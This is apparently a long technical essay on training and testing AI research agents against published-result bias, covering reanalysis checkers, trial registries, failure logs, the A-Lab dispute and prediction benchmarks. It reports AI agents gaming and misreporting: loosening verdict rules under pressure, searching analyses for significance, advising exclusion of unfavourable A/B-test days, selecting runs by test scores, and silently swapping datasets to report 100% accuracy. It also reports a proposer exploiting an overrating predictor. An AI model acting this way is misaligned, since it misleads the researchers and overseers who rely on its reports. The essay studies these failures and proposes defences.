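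Each run could cost at most $5, so checking 1,000 labels this way would cost no more than $25,000. That does not cover finding the data or writing out each claim, which people did in this study. By comparison, the Brazilian replication project spent about $3,700 on each experiment.

For 11 of the 180 studies, no run produced a usable effect size. The model reached the original conclusion in 80% of the other 169 and came within 0.05 of the original effect size in 24%. Counting the 11 as failures lowers these figures to about 75% and 22%. The researchers had started with 251 suitable findings but dropped 71 before the test, 61 of them because the data were missing or private. The model reached the original conclusion for about 54% of the 251.

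In some of the 169 cases, the original data were unavailable, so the researchers used data from a later replication. If the effect was absent from the new data, even a faultless analysis would have disagreed with the original paper.

For 82 of the studies, they could compare the model with the human analysts from SCORE's robustness project.

| Agreement with the original paper | Model | Human analysts |
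|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |
| Effect size within 0.05 | 40% | 28% |
| Effect size within 0.20 | 65% | 66% |

The model matched more effect sizes in these studies than overall because the original data were available for most of them. The totals imply that it matched about two-thirds of the conclusions but only 9% of the effect sizes in the remaining 87 studies.

Holtdirk and colleagues warn against concluding from the table that the model outperformed the human analysts. The analysts were free to choose their own approach, while the model was instructed to test the paper's claim. Its effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with the analysts'. This closeness to the published results may be a weakness for a developer who wants an independent opinion of a paper.

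A checker's agreement also provides little evidence that a claim is true if the checker agrees with nearly every claim. Suppose 50 of 100 claims are false, roughly the share of SCORE papers that failed to replicate in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. If a checker agrees with 95 of the claims, at least 45 of those 95 are false, because its five disagreements can catch at most five false claims. Its agreement can raise the probability that a claim is true from 50% to at most 53%. If it agreed with only 74 claims, the maximum would be 68%. Automated reruns are more useful for finding labels to investigate than for certifying the rest.

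### When the checker knows the answer

A model may agree with a paper because it had access to the paper's findings. Holtdirk and colleagues looked for signs of this. The model matched 24% of effect sizes with or without the methods section, and 22% when given only the abstract. Asking it to be supportive or sceptical changed the rate by only four percentage points. The researchers also asked it to state effect sizes without the data, and found that memorisation did not explain the main results.

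However, every version of the task included the claim, and each claim stated the direction of the effect. The experiment therefore can't show how often a model would reach the same conclusion without knowing the paper's answer.

A user can unintentionally add to the pressure on an agent to match published results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gives the example of a lead researcher who tells an agent to "make sure our reproduction aligns with the published findings." If the numbers don't match, the agent should report that, but it might instead try different specifications until one fits, then describe the search as a robustness check.

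*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) tested a more explicit instruction, which told two agents to choose the defensible analysis whose result was closest to the hypothesis. The estimates barely changed. The share that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicted, rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, with overlapping confidence intervals. But the first agent still reversed its verdict on the hypothesis.

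The other agent made its test easier to pass. In five of 20 runs, it counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two coefficients was significantly negative. Under the normal prompt, it did this in one of 20 runs. If neither effect existed and the two tests were independent, this rule would raise the chance of false support from 2.5% to 4.9%. A developer can prevent both problems by having a fixed program turn the estimates into a verdict.

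Agents don't resist such pressure consistently. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) found that frontier agents refused to search for significant results in one setting but searched for them in up to 100% of their analyses in another. Good behavior on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of good behavior on another.

The same behaviour occurs in commercial use. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff analyse A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. In some sessions, the agent recommended tricks such as removing days with unfavourable readings. Some users got such advice by asking whether there was any valid reason to exclude a particular date, or whether any seven-day period was significant.

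In a 28-day test of a change that does nothing, checking each of the four weeks separately gives a 19% chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 threshold. Checking all 22 possible seven-day periods gives a higher chance, because they include those four weeks. Agents can run such searches quickly, so the company now audits completed sessions to find them.

### Reporting only the favourable runs

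An agent that never adjusts an analysis can still mislead by running several and reporting only the best. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) audited Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. They used an invented pattern-recognition task that the underlying models could not have seen in training.

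Good practice is to choose between runs by their training and validation scores and keep the test data for a final check. The auditors took sets of five runs and reversed the test scores, so that the run with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A system that ignored the test scores would still make the same choices.

| Run that the system selected | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
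|---|---|---|
| Best run, original test scores | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Best run, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst run, original test scores | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst run, reversed test scores | 10.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems favoured runs that did well on the test data, which inflates the results they report. Neither trained on the test data, but both sometimes replaced the supplied dataset with a smaller or synthetic one, and they did not always disclose this in their papers. The AI Scientist v2 replaced the dataset in five of 20 runs. In three of those, it reported 100% accuracy, although the auditors had mislabelled enough of the test data to limit a legitimate score to about 70 or 80%. Both systems date from 2025, so a developer should repeat the audit on current ones.

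This kind of selection could easily distort a reanalysis. Suppose a claim is so fragile that only 30% of an agent's runs support it. If the agent makes five independent runs and reports any that supports the claim, the claim passes 83% of the time. If a majority of the five must support it, the claim passes 16% of the time.

The finished paper usually doesn't reveal the selection. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect four kinds of flaw, including this kind of selection, in a set of projects, half of which were flawed. The model was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time with the logs and code as well.

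Even that detector would produce many false alarms where flaws are rare. It caught 78% of flawed projects but also flagged 30% of sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 projects were flawed, it would flag 78 flawed projects and 270 sound ones, so a person would have to review the flagged projects before anyone penalised the agent.

### Blinding the checker and fixing the plan

A developer can hide the published result by turning the claim into a question. For example, "Music raises exam scores" becomes "Does music change exam scores, and in which direction?" The agent should also have no access to the web or to the paper's abstract, results and discussion. It may still recognise a well-known study, so the developer can first ask it to state the result without the data. If it succeeds, the developer can treat its later agreement with the paper as weaker evidence for the claim.

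The agent should then commit to a plan before it sees any outcomes. It can read a description of the variables and specify the sample, exclusions, statistical model and rule for reaching a verdict. The system stores the plan and runs it on the data. If the plan has to change later, for example because a variable turns out to be mostly missing, the system records the change and the reason.

A fixed plan stops the agent from choosing an analysis by its result, but another reasonable plan might still give a different answer. Aczel and colleagues make this point about preregistration by human researchers. Several agents should therefore write plans independently, and the developer should use all the results. The system should keep the log here too, so that nobody can leave out a run.

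If an agent has worked without a fixed plan, the developer can still test it for selective reporting. The method in *Inference after coding agents* reruns the agent on many subsamples of the data and estimates how much more likely the agent is to choose an analysis when that analysis looks favourable. The method then uses this estimate to correct the reported statistics.

For a simple randomised experiment, the developer can also make copies of the data with the treatment labels shuffled, which removes any real effect. An agent that runs one planned test on each of 200 shuffled copies of the music study should find a significant difference in about ten. If an agent finds a difference in 40, it is probably trying analyses until one is significant, or using a faulty test, and its verdict on the real data deserves little weight.

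## Collecting new evidence in place of published labels

A result that arose by chance can pass every check that uses the original data. To catch it, a developer needs evidence that would exist regardless of how the result turned out. Some of that evidence is already in registries and laboratory records and costs little to collect. Simulators and new experiments cost more, and the price of an animal study can exceed the value of all the training questions that depend on it.

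### Registered reports and trial registries

Journals commit to publishing registered reports before the results are known, so these papers include many more null results. The psychology comparison that Lee cites comes from Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021). *An Excess of Positive Results* looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 standard papers and 71 registered reports, and found positive results in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports. The researchers think less publication bias and fewer false positives in registered reports could plausibly explain the gap. Psychologists may also choose this format for hypotheses they are less sure about.

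Registered reports could supply the "no" labels that ordinary journals lack, but how far to trust those labels depends on statistical power. Suppose the reports are free of bias and 5% of tests of nonexistent effects come out positive. If s is the share of hypotheses that are true, then:

0.44 = power × s + 0.05 × (1 − s)

| Power | Hypotheses that are true | "Yes" labels that are right | "No" labels that are right |
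|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 46% | 94% | 92% |
| 60% | 71% | 97% | 49% |

At 60% power, about half of the "no" labels are wrong, and an agent trained on them would learn to deny real effects. A developer should therefore take null results only from studies large enough to detect an effect worth knowing about. The 71 reports were all that Scheel and colleagues had as of November 2018. More have appeared since, but such reports are better suited to balancing a larger training set than to replacing it.

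Trial registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov are a bigger source for medicine. Researchers use them to describe a trial and its main outcome, usually before they have results. A developer can turn the registered outcome into a question and take the answer from the posted results, even if no journal published the trial. Lee cites an estimate that over 90% of drug candidates entering clinical trials never reach approval, so registries should contain many more failures than journals.

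Not every failure means that a drug doesn't work. A company may run out of money, or a trial may stop because too few patients enrolled. Lee suggests separating sound experiments that found no effect from experiments with flawed methods and from cases where nobody can tell which it was. Only a null result from a sound experiment should become a "no" label.

Lee also proposes a test of whether such records help. Models would forecast trial outcomes after reading nothing, related successes, related failures, both, or both with the causes of failure. Lee expects reading only about successes to make the forecasts worse than reading nothing, but has not run the test.

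### Failed chemical reactions

Chemists often run reactions that fail, but they seldom publish the failures. The review *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence* describes this as a known limitation for machine learning and recommends electronic lab notebooks, which store every reaction in a consistent format.

Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, tested what a model can learn from failed reactions. They started with a language model trained to predict reaction products on about 396,000 reactions from US patents, which record mostly successes. Their main test used reactions that attach a halogen atom, such as bromine, to a specific position on a ring-shaped molecule. A "failure" was the same reaction with the atom in the wrong position.

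The researchers first trained a classifier to tell successful reactions from failed ones. They then trained the language model to propose products through reinforcement learning, using the classifier's output as the reward. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on only the successful reactions.

| Successes used in training | Accuracy after fine-tuning on successes | Accuracy after reinforcement learning with 748 failures added |
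|---|---|---|
| 22 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 | 68.5% | 63.2% |

With 22 successes, fine-tuning did not improve the model, and reinforcement learning improved it by 3.6 percentage points, or about six of the 164 test reactions. With 220 successes, ordinary fine-tuning was better by five points. Failures helped when successes were scarce, but adding 198 successes helped much more than adding 748 failures.

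The researchers generated the 748 failed reactions by moving the halogen atom. Nobody had run these reactions in a laboratory, but generating them this way is reasonable for this reaction because chemists know where the atom should go. The comparison also changed both the training method and the data, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the failed reactions.

Toniato and colleagues then used real screening experiments, counting any reaction with a yield of 1% or less as a failure. Using these failures produced small gains. When successes were scarce, accuracy on the validation data rose from 61.0% to 64.4%. On the test data, the right product appeared among the model's top ten predictions 44.1% of the time, up from 42.7%.

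The classifier also needs checking, since it is the verifier here. In the worst of five random splits of the halogen data, it classified only 64% of test reactions correctly, and the language model also did worst on that split.

### Complete logs of machine-learning experiments

In machine learning, a developer can record failures by saving every run. Published comparisons are a poor substitute for these records. Lee cites a review of 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations for fluids. Of those papers, 93% claimed to beat standard methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines.

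Wang and colleagues built a log of 2,653 experiments to study research world models, which are language models that predict an experiment's result before anyone runs it. The experiments cover nine setups, from training small language models to speeding up a finished model, and took 171,862 hours on H100 graphics processors. At the researchers' assumed rate of $3 an hour, the computing cost is about $516,000.

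Claude Opus 5 received a description of a proposed change and predicted how much it would improve the result. In some tests, it also received earlier records from the same setup. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no relation.

| Type of experiment | Earlier records supplied | Correlation without records | Correlation with records |
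|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Training a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Teaching a model mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning for coding | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Speeding up a finished model | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

On average, the records raised the correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. The coding experiments had the fewest records and the lowest final score. For this task, data from real experiments mattered more than the choice of model. When the researchers repeated one setup with 13 language models, the weakest model with records (0.64) slightly outperformed the strongest without them (0.62).

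Records from other setups helped less, raising the average correlation across five kinds of pretraining from 0.63 to 0.73. Findings from other setups can also mislead. For example, a variant of Muon, a training method, had mostly helped elsewhere, so a simple statistical predictor predicted it would help in a setup called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made training worse. Claude had predicted the loss almost exactly without seeing any records. A log can include the starting point that determined the result, which a published label such as "this variant improves training" leaves out.

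Predicting how well 16 proposed changes would work also cost only about $6.30, compared with about $127 for running one typical experiment. When the model could pick three of the 16 to run, giving it records from the same setup reduced the gap between the best of its picks and the best of the 16 by 58% on average.

### Predicted gains as a reward

A prediction this cheap can replace most experiments in reinforcement learning. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used predictions this way in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. They trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose improvements to small language models and rewarded each proposal based on the gain that GPT-6-sol, a second model, predicted. They estimated that testing all 25,600 proposals from a typical training run would cost over $16 million.

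GPT-6-sol began with the records of 100 real experiments. At three points in training, the researchers ran some of the proposals it rated highest and added the results, for 200 real experiments in all. The experiments and the predictions cost about $40,000, and the reinforcement learning brought the total to about $56,000.

To check the predictions, they ran four proposals for each of a set of unseen research problems and counted how often GPT-6-sol had ranked a pair correctly. With regular updates, it was right 61 to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Without them, its accuracy fell from 72% early in training to 37% by the end, because the proposing model had learned to make proposals that GPT-6-sol overrated.

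One of these was a change to Nanochat's optimiser, the part of training that adjusts the model's weights. GPT-6-sol predicted a clear gain, but the real result was a clear loss. The change's share of the training proposals for Nanochat grew from 30% to 79% without updates, but fell to 8% with updates, which added the failed result to the records.

The choice of experiments mattered as much as their number. Lin and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the second hundred of 200 real experiments on conventional language models. The gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

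| How they chose the second 100 experiments | Average real gain per proposal |
|---|---|
| Highest-rated current proposals | 17.1 |
| Random records, added before training | 14.8 |
| Random current proposals | 10.8 |

A developer with a limited budget should therefore test the proposals that currently earn the most reward. The predictor may have overrated these proposals, so the developer still needs a random sample to estimate how often the reward is wrong.

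Before training, the model's proposals made things worse on average (−7.9). Training improved them, but 39% still did harm.

### Simulators of cells

In biology, a simulator can supply the reward when an experiment would be too slow. In *rbio1*, Istrate, Milletari and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter language model to answer questions such as whether reducing the activity of one gene in a liver cancer cell line changes the activity of another. They had experimental data for four cell lines. For each cell line, they trained a small neural network on the other three and used its predicted probabilities as the reward.

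The resulting models did about as well as those rewarded with real measurements and found more of the true effects. Experiments are still needed, because the neural network was trained on experimental measurements from three cell lines, which it extended to a fourth. It might fail on a type of cell that differs more from those it was trained on.

They also tried rewarding agreement with the Gene Ontology, a curated database of what genes do. This made the model better at finding real effects but also produced more false alarms, much as an agent trained on mostly positive papers might predict positive results too often. Training on experimental data afterwards corrected the imbalance. Reversing the order made the results worse, so a developer who combines published knowledge with measurements should probably train on the measurements last.

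Biohub's *Reasoning with cells*, an article on the same model, acknowledges that simulated outcomes could make a model less accurate. The team checked for this by comparing their model with other language models. Outperforming them doesn't rule out errors learned from the simulator, so the most important comparison is with real measurements held out from both the simulator and the agent.

### Laboratory measurements of proteins

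Protein engineers can often measure thousands of variants at once, which makes rewards from real experiments practical. *Aligning protein-generative models to experimental fitness with ProteinDPO* adapts a method that developers use to train chatbots on human preferences. The model learns to favour more stable proteins from data that rank them by measured stability, so the reward does not depend on published conclusions.

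*Conditioning Protein Language Models Using High-Throughput Sequence-Fitness Data Collection* used the same approach with over 100,000 measured variants of one enzyme family. *Functional alignment of protein language models via reinforcement learning* covers five protein families and describes unusually bright versions of a fluorescent protein. In *Functional protein design and enhancement with ontology reinforcement iteration*, He, Qin and colleagues repeated the whole cycle, updating the model with new measurements before it designed the next proteins.

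Reinforcement learning may not be the best choice when there is less data. *Steering Generative Models with Experimental Data for Protein Fitness Optimization* considers projects with only a few hundred measurements and finds advantages in using the measurements to steer what a protein model generates, without changing the model.

These models design proteins and don't read papers or plan studies. But a developer could use the same measurements to grade a research agent, for example by asking it which of two variants is more stable. The developer would have to ask only about what was measured, because stability in a test tube is a poor label for whether a protein would work as a drug.

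### The A-Lab dispute

A laboratory that runs its own experiments still has to interpret the results. A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, uses robots to mix and heat powders, and measures how the product scatters X-rays. Software compares the pattern with the one expected from the target material and classifies the synthesis as a success or failure. In November 2023, the team reported 41 new inorganic compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days, according to Chemistry World.

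Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the results and concluded that none of the materials was new. They found at least one error in 35 of the 36 syntheses that the A-Lab paper classed as full successes:

- In 24, nothing showed that the atoms had the predicted arrangement, and a known material with a more random arrangement could explain the data.
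- In 18, the expected pattern fitted the measured one very poorly.
- In eight, the team had replaced the predicted structure with a different one for the comparison.
- In three, the compound was correctly identified but already known.

One of A-Lab's targets contained magnesium, nickel and oxygen, with the two metals in fixed, alternating positions. That arrangement should produce an extra peak in the X-ray pattern, but the peak was missing. The pattern matched a mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides that chemists have studied for years, in which the metals are randomly distributed. A-Lab's software mainly looked for a match with its target. Leeman and colleagues argue that a laboratory claiming a new material must also test whether known materials explain the data.

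In VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, conceded about the X-ray analysis that "a human can perform a higher-quality [XRD] refinement". He maintained that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later reanalysed the patterns by hand in *Author Correction*. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and called the other four inconclusive. They also explained that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

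The correction and the critique still seem to disagree widely, with the correction finding 36 of 40 results right and the critique finding 35 of 36 flawed. Part of the difference probably comes from what each counts as success. A-Lab did well if a product only needs the right ingredients and a randomly arranged version of the predicted structure, but badly if the product must have the predicted arrangement and be new to science.

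An agent rewarded by the original software would have learned from the looser definition. The software's errors would also have been systematic, because it could count a known, disordered material as the ordered target. The agent could earn reward for remaking known materials as if they were new, by choosing targets whose disordered versions are easy to make.

### Quality control for new experiments

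New experiments also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a dead cell culture or a departure from the protocol. If nobody had checked the 143 Brazilian replications, many of the 53 invalid ones could have looked like evidence against the original findings.

Suppose a finding has a 50% chance of being true, and a valid experiment would detect a real effect 90% of the time. If the experiment finds no effect, the probability that the finding is true drops to 9%. But if 37% of experiments fail unnoticed, as in Brazil, and a failed experiment always shows no effect, the same result lowers the probability only to 31%. A developer who labels findings false whenever an experiment shows no effect will therefore add many more wrong labels if failed experiments go unnoticed.

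A positive control, which tests the same procedure on a known effect, can reveal this problem. If the effect does not appear, the laboratory discards the result. A negative control, with no effect to find, can reveal contamination or faulty software. The person or program that judges whether a run is valid should not know which answer would earn the agent a reward.

Experiments need repeating even when nothing goes wrong, because results vary by chance. In Wang and colleagues' setup for training their smallest OLMo3 model, runs that differed only in random seed had a standard deviation of 0.0054 bits per byte. If an agent tried 16 useless changes once each, the best would appear to improve the model by about 0.010 bits per byte on average, purely by luck. Rewarding the agent for its best single run would therefore reproduce publication bias. Rerunning the best change with new seeds, and rewarding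 only the new result, removes the advantage of a lucky first run.

### When a test is worth its cost

A developer can't test every finding. A simple rule is to test one when:

chance it is wrong × number of tasks that rely on it × loss per task > cost of the test

The developer estimates the loss per task, which is the harm done by one training or grading task with a wrong label, including wasted computing and bad advice later. For the chance of being wrong, the developer can convert a replication forecast into the probability that the finding is false. The developer shouldn't set this chance low just because nobody has contradicted the claim. Most of the unchallenged claims failed when ReproSci tested them, although many had been chosen because they looked suspicious.

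The next table applies the rule to a claim that a new component improves small language models and a claim that a drug shrinks tumours in mice. Testing the first claim takes three runs with the component and three without, at Wang and colleagues' typical price of $127 each. The $50,000 cost of the animal experiment and the other inputs are assumptions.

| | Computational claim | Animal finding |
|---|---|---|
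| Chance it is wrong | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Tasks that rely on it | 1,000 | 200 |
| Loss per task if it is wrong | $5 | $5 |
| Expected loss | $2,000 | $600 |
| Cost of the test | $762 | $50,000 |
| Tasks needed to justify the test | 381 | 16,667 |
| Decision | Test | Don't test |

The animal finding is more likely to be wrong, but testing it would cost about 83 times the expected loss. The test would not be worth running even if the forecast were far off.

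The rule assumes that the developer would otherwise keep the label. Dropping it loses only the benefit of the tasks if the finding is true. If a correct label is worth $2 per task, dropping the animal finding loses only 0.4 × 200 × $2 = $160 on average, so the developer should drop it. Dropping the computational claim loses 0.6 × 1,000 × $2 = $1,200, which is still more than the $762 cost of the test. A test is worth at most the smaller of the losses from keeping the label and from dropping it, so a finding that is almost certainly wrong is rarely worth testing.

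A test that misses some errors is worth less. If the six runs expose only 70% of false claims, the expected saving over keeping the label falls from $2,000 to $1,400. That figure does not account for true claims that the test wrongly rejects.

The decision on the animal finding could change if the agent's work leads to real experiments. If a company would otherwise start 20 follow-up studies at $10,000 each, the expected loss is 0.6 × 20 × $10,000 = $120,000, so the $50,000 test is worth running first. When several findings are worth testing but the budget can't cover them all, the developer should start with those that save the most per dollar of testing.

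### Choosing a strategy for each field

In machine learning, the developer can usually run the experiment, and keeping a complete log improves later predictions. The main limit is scale, because a change that helps a small model may not help one that costs millions of dollars to train.

Chemistry and protein engineering also allow many tests at once, but each measurement supports only a narrow conclusion. A screening experiment can show that a reaction gave almost no product under one set of conditions, but not that it can never work, so the developer should keep the conditions in the label. In materials science, A-Lab could make samples faster than its software could reliably identify them, so spending money on expert analysis would probably improve the labels more than buying another robot.

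In psychology, recruiting new participants is often affordable, and registered reports supply some null results. A developer could replicate the findings used in the most tasks and take the remaining "no" labels from well-powered registered reports.

New tests are least feasible in medicine. A developer can't repeat a trial as large as STICS to correct one answer about statins, and a cheaper experiment in cells or mice would answer a different question. Trial registries are the better source. If they contain no adequate trial, the developer should leave the question out or reward the agent for giving a probability.

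## Testing whether the trained researcher tracks the truth

Some labels will still be wrong however a developer cleans or replaces them. Held-out questions from the same papers share those errors, so the test needs claims that other researchers have already checked with new data.

### The procedure

The developer saves a copy of the model before reinforcement learning on published labels begins, then gives that copy and the trained agent the same test.

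1. Collect claims that researchers have tried to replicate, both successes and failures. Record both effect sizes, the type of study and the date when the outcome became public. Prefer outcomes that became public after the model's training data ended, and keep all the claims out of the training questions.
2. Add true nulls, which are questions about effects that almost certainly don't exist. The candidate genes for depression are good examples, and well-powered null results from registered reports also work.
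3. Write every question in the same style, so that the nulls don't stand out.
4. Ask how likely a new study of a given size is to find a significant effect in a stated direction, and how large the effect would be.
5. Calculate Brier scores and effect-size errors for each field and for the whole set.

Asking the questions without any papers tests what the agent has come to believe, while adding the original paper to the prompt tests how well it weighs evidence.

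In the second version, the agent should beat a simple statistical model. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained such models on four replication projects. The models predicted 70% of outcomes correctly, and 71% in a further project whose results the researchers had not used. An agent that does no better adds little to what a few statistics from the original paper provide.

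### Agreement with papers and with replications

The main question is whether training raised the agent's agreement with the original papers more than its agreement with the replications. Suppose the test has 400 positive claims, 200 that replicated and 200 that did not. The table shows an agent before training and three ways it might turn out afterward.

| | "Yes" to the 200 that replicated | "Yes" to the 200 that failed | Agreement with papers | Agreement with replications |
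|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 140 | 100 | 60% | 60% |
| Learned to trust papers | 190 | 170 | 90% | 55% |
| Learned to tell claims apart | 170 | 70 | 60% | 75% |
| Learned some of both | 180 | 110 | 72.5% | 67.5% |

The agent that learned to trust papers gained 30 points of agreement with them but lost five points of agreement with the replications. A developer who looked only at the fourth column would think this was the best of the three results.

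Claims that replicated can't separate the two kinds of agreement, since the paper and the replication give the same answer. The whole difference comes from the failed claims:

rise in agreement with papers − rise in agreement with replications = 2 × (extra "yes" answers to failed claims) / (all claims)

For the agent that learned to trust papers, this is 2 × 70/400, or 35 points. The diagnostic therefore measures whether training made the agent more willing to endorse findings that failed. It would also flag the agent in the last row, even though that agent became more accurate overall. The developer should therefore report both columns.

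Some claims that fail to replicate are true, because replications sometimes miss real effects. In the earlier SCORE scenario, where 52% of positive findings are true and replications have 93% power, only about 7% of the failed claims would be true. If 75% of positive findings are true and power is 65%, about half of the failed claims would be true. An agent that learned the truth would then say "yes" to many of them and look as if it had learned to trust papers. The developer should use high-powered replications for this comparison and check the result against the true nulls, which don't have this problem.

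A similar comparison works for effect sizes. In SCORE, the median correlation was 0.25 in the original papers and 0.10 in the replications. If an agent's typical estimate rises from 0.15 to 0.22 during training, it has moved towards the papers and away from the replications.

### Warning signs

If a test includes many null results and failures, an agent that answers "yes" to nearly every question has probably learned the literature's bias toward reporting successes. The test needs those cases because "yes" is the correct answer when the effects are real.

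Estimates close to the original studies' effect sizes are also suspicious, even when the agent is right that the effects exist. A small error on each claim would be normal, but estimates that are too high for most claims suggest that the agent has learned to reproduce the inflation in published effect sizes.

Equal confidence across fields is harder to interpret. It is reasonable for economics and psychology, because SCORE found no clear differences between disciplines, but not for candidate-gene and genome-wide findings.

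### Tests that use published results

Several existing tests measure how well models predict research results, but many take their correct answers from papers. In BrainBench, introduced in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), test-takers must pick the original neuroscience abstract over a version with altered results. Language models were right 81% of the time and neuroscientists 63%, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*. BrainGPT, a model tuned on the neuroscience literature, reached 86%.

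The original abstract counts as correct whether or not its finding would replicate. Suppose the altered version is closer to the truth for 20 of every 100 abstracts. A model that always picked the version closer to the truth would score 80%, while one that picked the version journals would print could score 100%. BrainGPT's extra points might come from getting better at predicting either the truth or what journals print.

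The researchers scored models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, and counted the version with lower perplexity as the model's choice. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also excelled at the test. Success therefore doesn't require reading the way people do, although the models may still have learned real patterns in neuroscience.

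*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used newer and harder questions. Specialists wrote 405 questions based on physics, chemistry and biology papers that appeared after March 2025. Each question describes an experiment and asks what happened. The researchers turned off web search so models could not look up the papers.

The models got 14 to 26% right, and human experts got about 20%. Multiple-choice questions with three or four options made up 40% of the set. If each had one right option, guessing on those alone would score 10 to 13% overall, so the weakest models did little better than guessing.

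Experts were much better than the models at recognising which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy was about 5% on questions they thought nobody could answer without running the experiment, and about 80% on those they thought most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever confidence they reported. In BrainBench, models were more often right when they were confident. Part of this contrast may be explained by how confidence was measured, since BrainBench used the difference in perplexity and SciPredict asked the models to rate themselves.

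A good SciPredict score would show that an agent can predict what a new paper reports, but not whether the paper is right, because nobody repeated the experiments. The benchmark cost $336,000 to build, or about $830 per question. The same money would have paid for replications of about 90 experiments at the Brazilian project's price. The models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer current, and newer ones may have trained on the papers.

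*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) drew on 276 experiments from the economics literature, so its answer key also consists of published findings. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models read literature with a 2025 cutoff and write more than 90,000 proposals, then scored them by how closely they matched what the same research communities published in 2026. Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing their source expected the least from those that shared no idea with any human-written paper. This gives the measure some support, but an agent that avoided a popular topic because the topic's founding result was false would still lose points.

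### Tests that use measured effects

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) assembled an archive that is less exposed to publication bias. It contains 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 simulated the participants' responses, and its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured ones.

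The final version, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. Its predictions still correlated strongly with the results of studies that had not been published or posted online when its training data ended, so the correlation can't have come only from memorized papers.

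Correlation ignores scale, so a model that predicted every effect at three times its true size would still have a correlation of 1. GPT-4's predictions were systematically too large, and so were the simulated effects in Cui and colleagues' experiments. A tester should therefore report the ratio of predicted to measured effects alongside the correlation. The researchers also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, which compare many treatments at once. Correlations were lower there, but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

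This shows that a model can predict effects it has not read about, but not that it will keep that ability after being trained to agree with papers. To find out, the developer would have to run the same test before and after training.

### Tests that use expert opinion

Some research skills, such as choosing a promising project, have no measured outcome to test against, so benchmarks use human judgements. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, a large conference, and labelled with the reviewers' scores for soundness.

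In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. The two proposals in each pair were scored by the same researcher, with strong confidence, at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

Researchers who had not taken part in that person's discussion agreed with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The other models' scores were all within the range that guessing could produce, including those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which came out after Fable 5 and are among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

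If two researchers made independent errors equally often, 77% agreement would mean each was right about 87% of the time. But researchers who had learned the same mistaken belief from the same papers would also agree often. Discussing the proposals and keeping only confident scores made the labels more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked better. So an agent could fail TASTE because its judgement is poor or because it disagrees with the researchers for good reasons.

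On the benchmark, Baig and colleagues also found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. This problem could affect any test with paired choices, so testers should present every pair in both orders and average the answers.

### How many claims a test needs

For a rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 / number of claims)

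| Claims | Margin either way | A test or dataset of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 27 points | Education papers in SCORE |
| 41 | 15 points | Round 3 of the forecasting challenge |
| 92 | 10 points | TASTE |
| 164 | 8 points | All the papers replicated in SCORE |
| 400 | 5 points | |

With 41 claims, an agent that gets half of them right could have a true accuracy from about 35 to 65%. Comparing two fields takes more claims, about 390 in each for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in accuracy. SCORE tested only 274 claims across all six of its disciplines, so most fields have too few replications for a test of their own. Scores by field are worth recording, but a developer shouldn't choose between two versions of an agent because one did better on 13 education papers.

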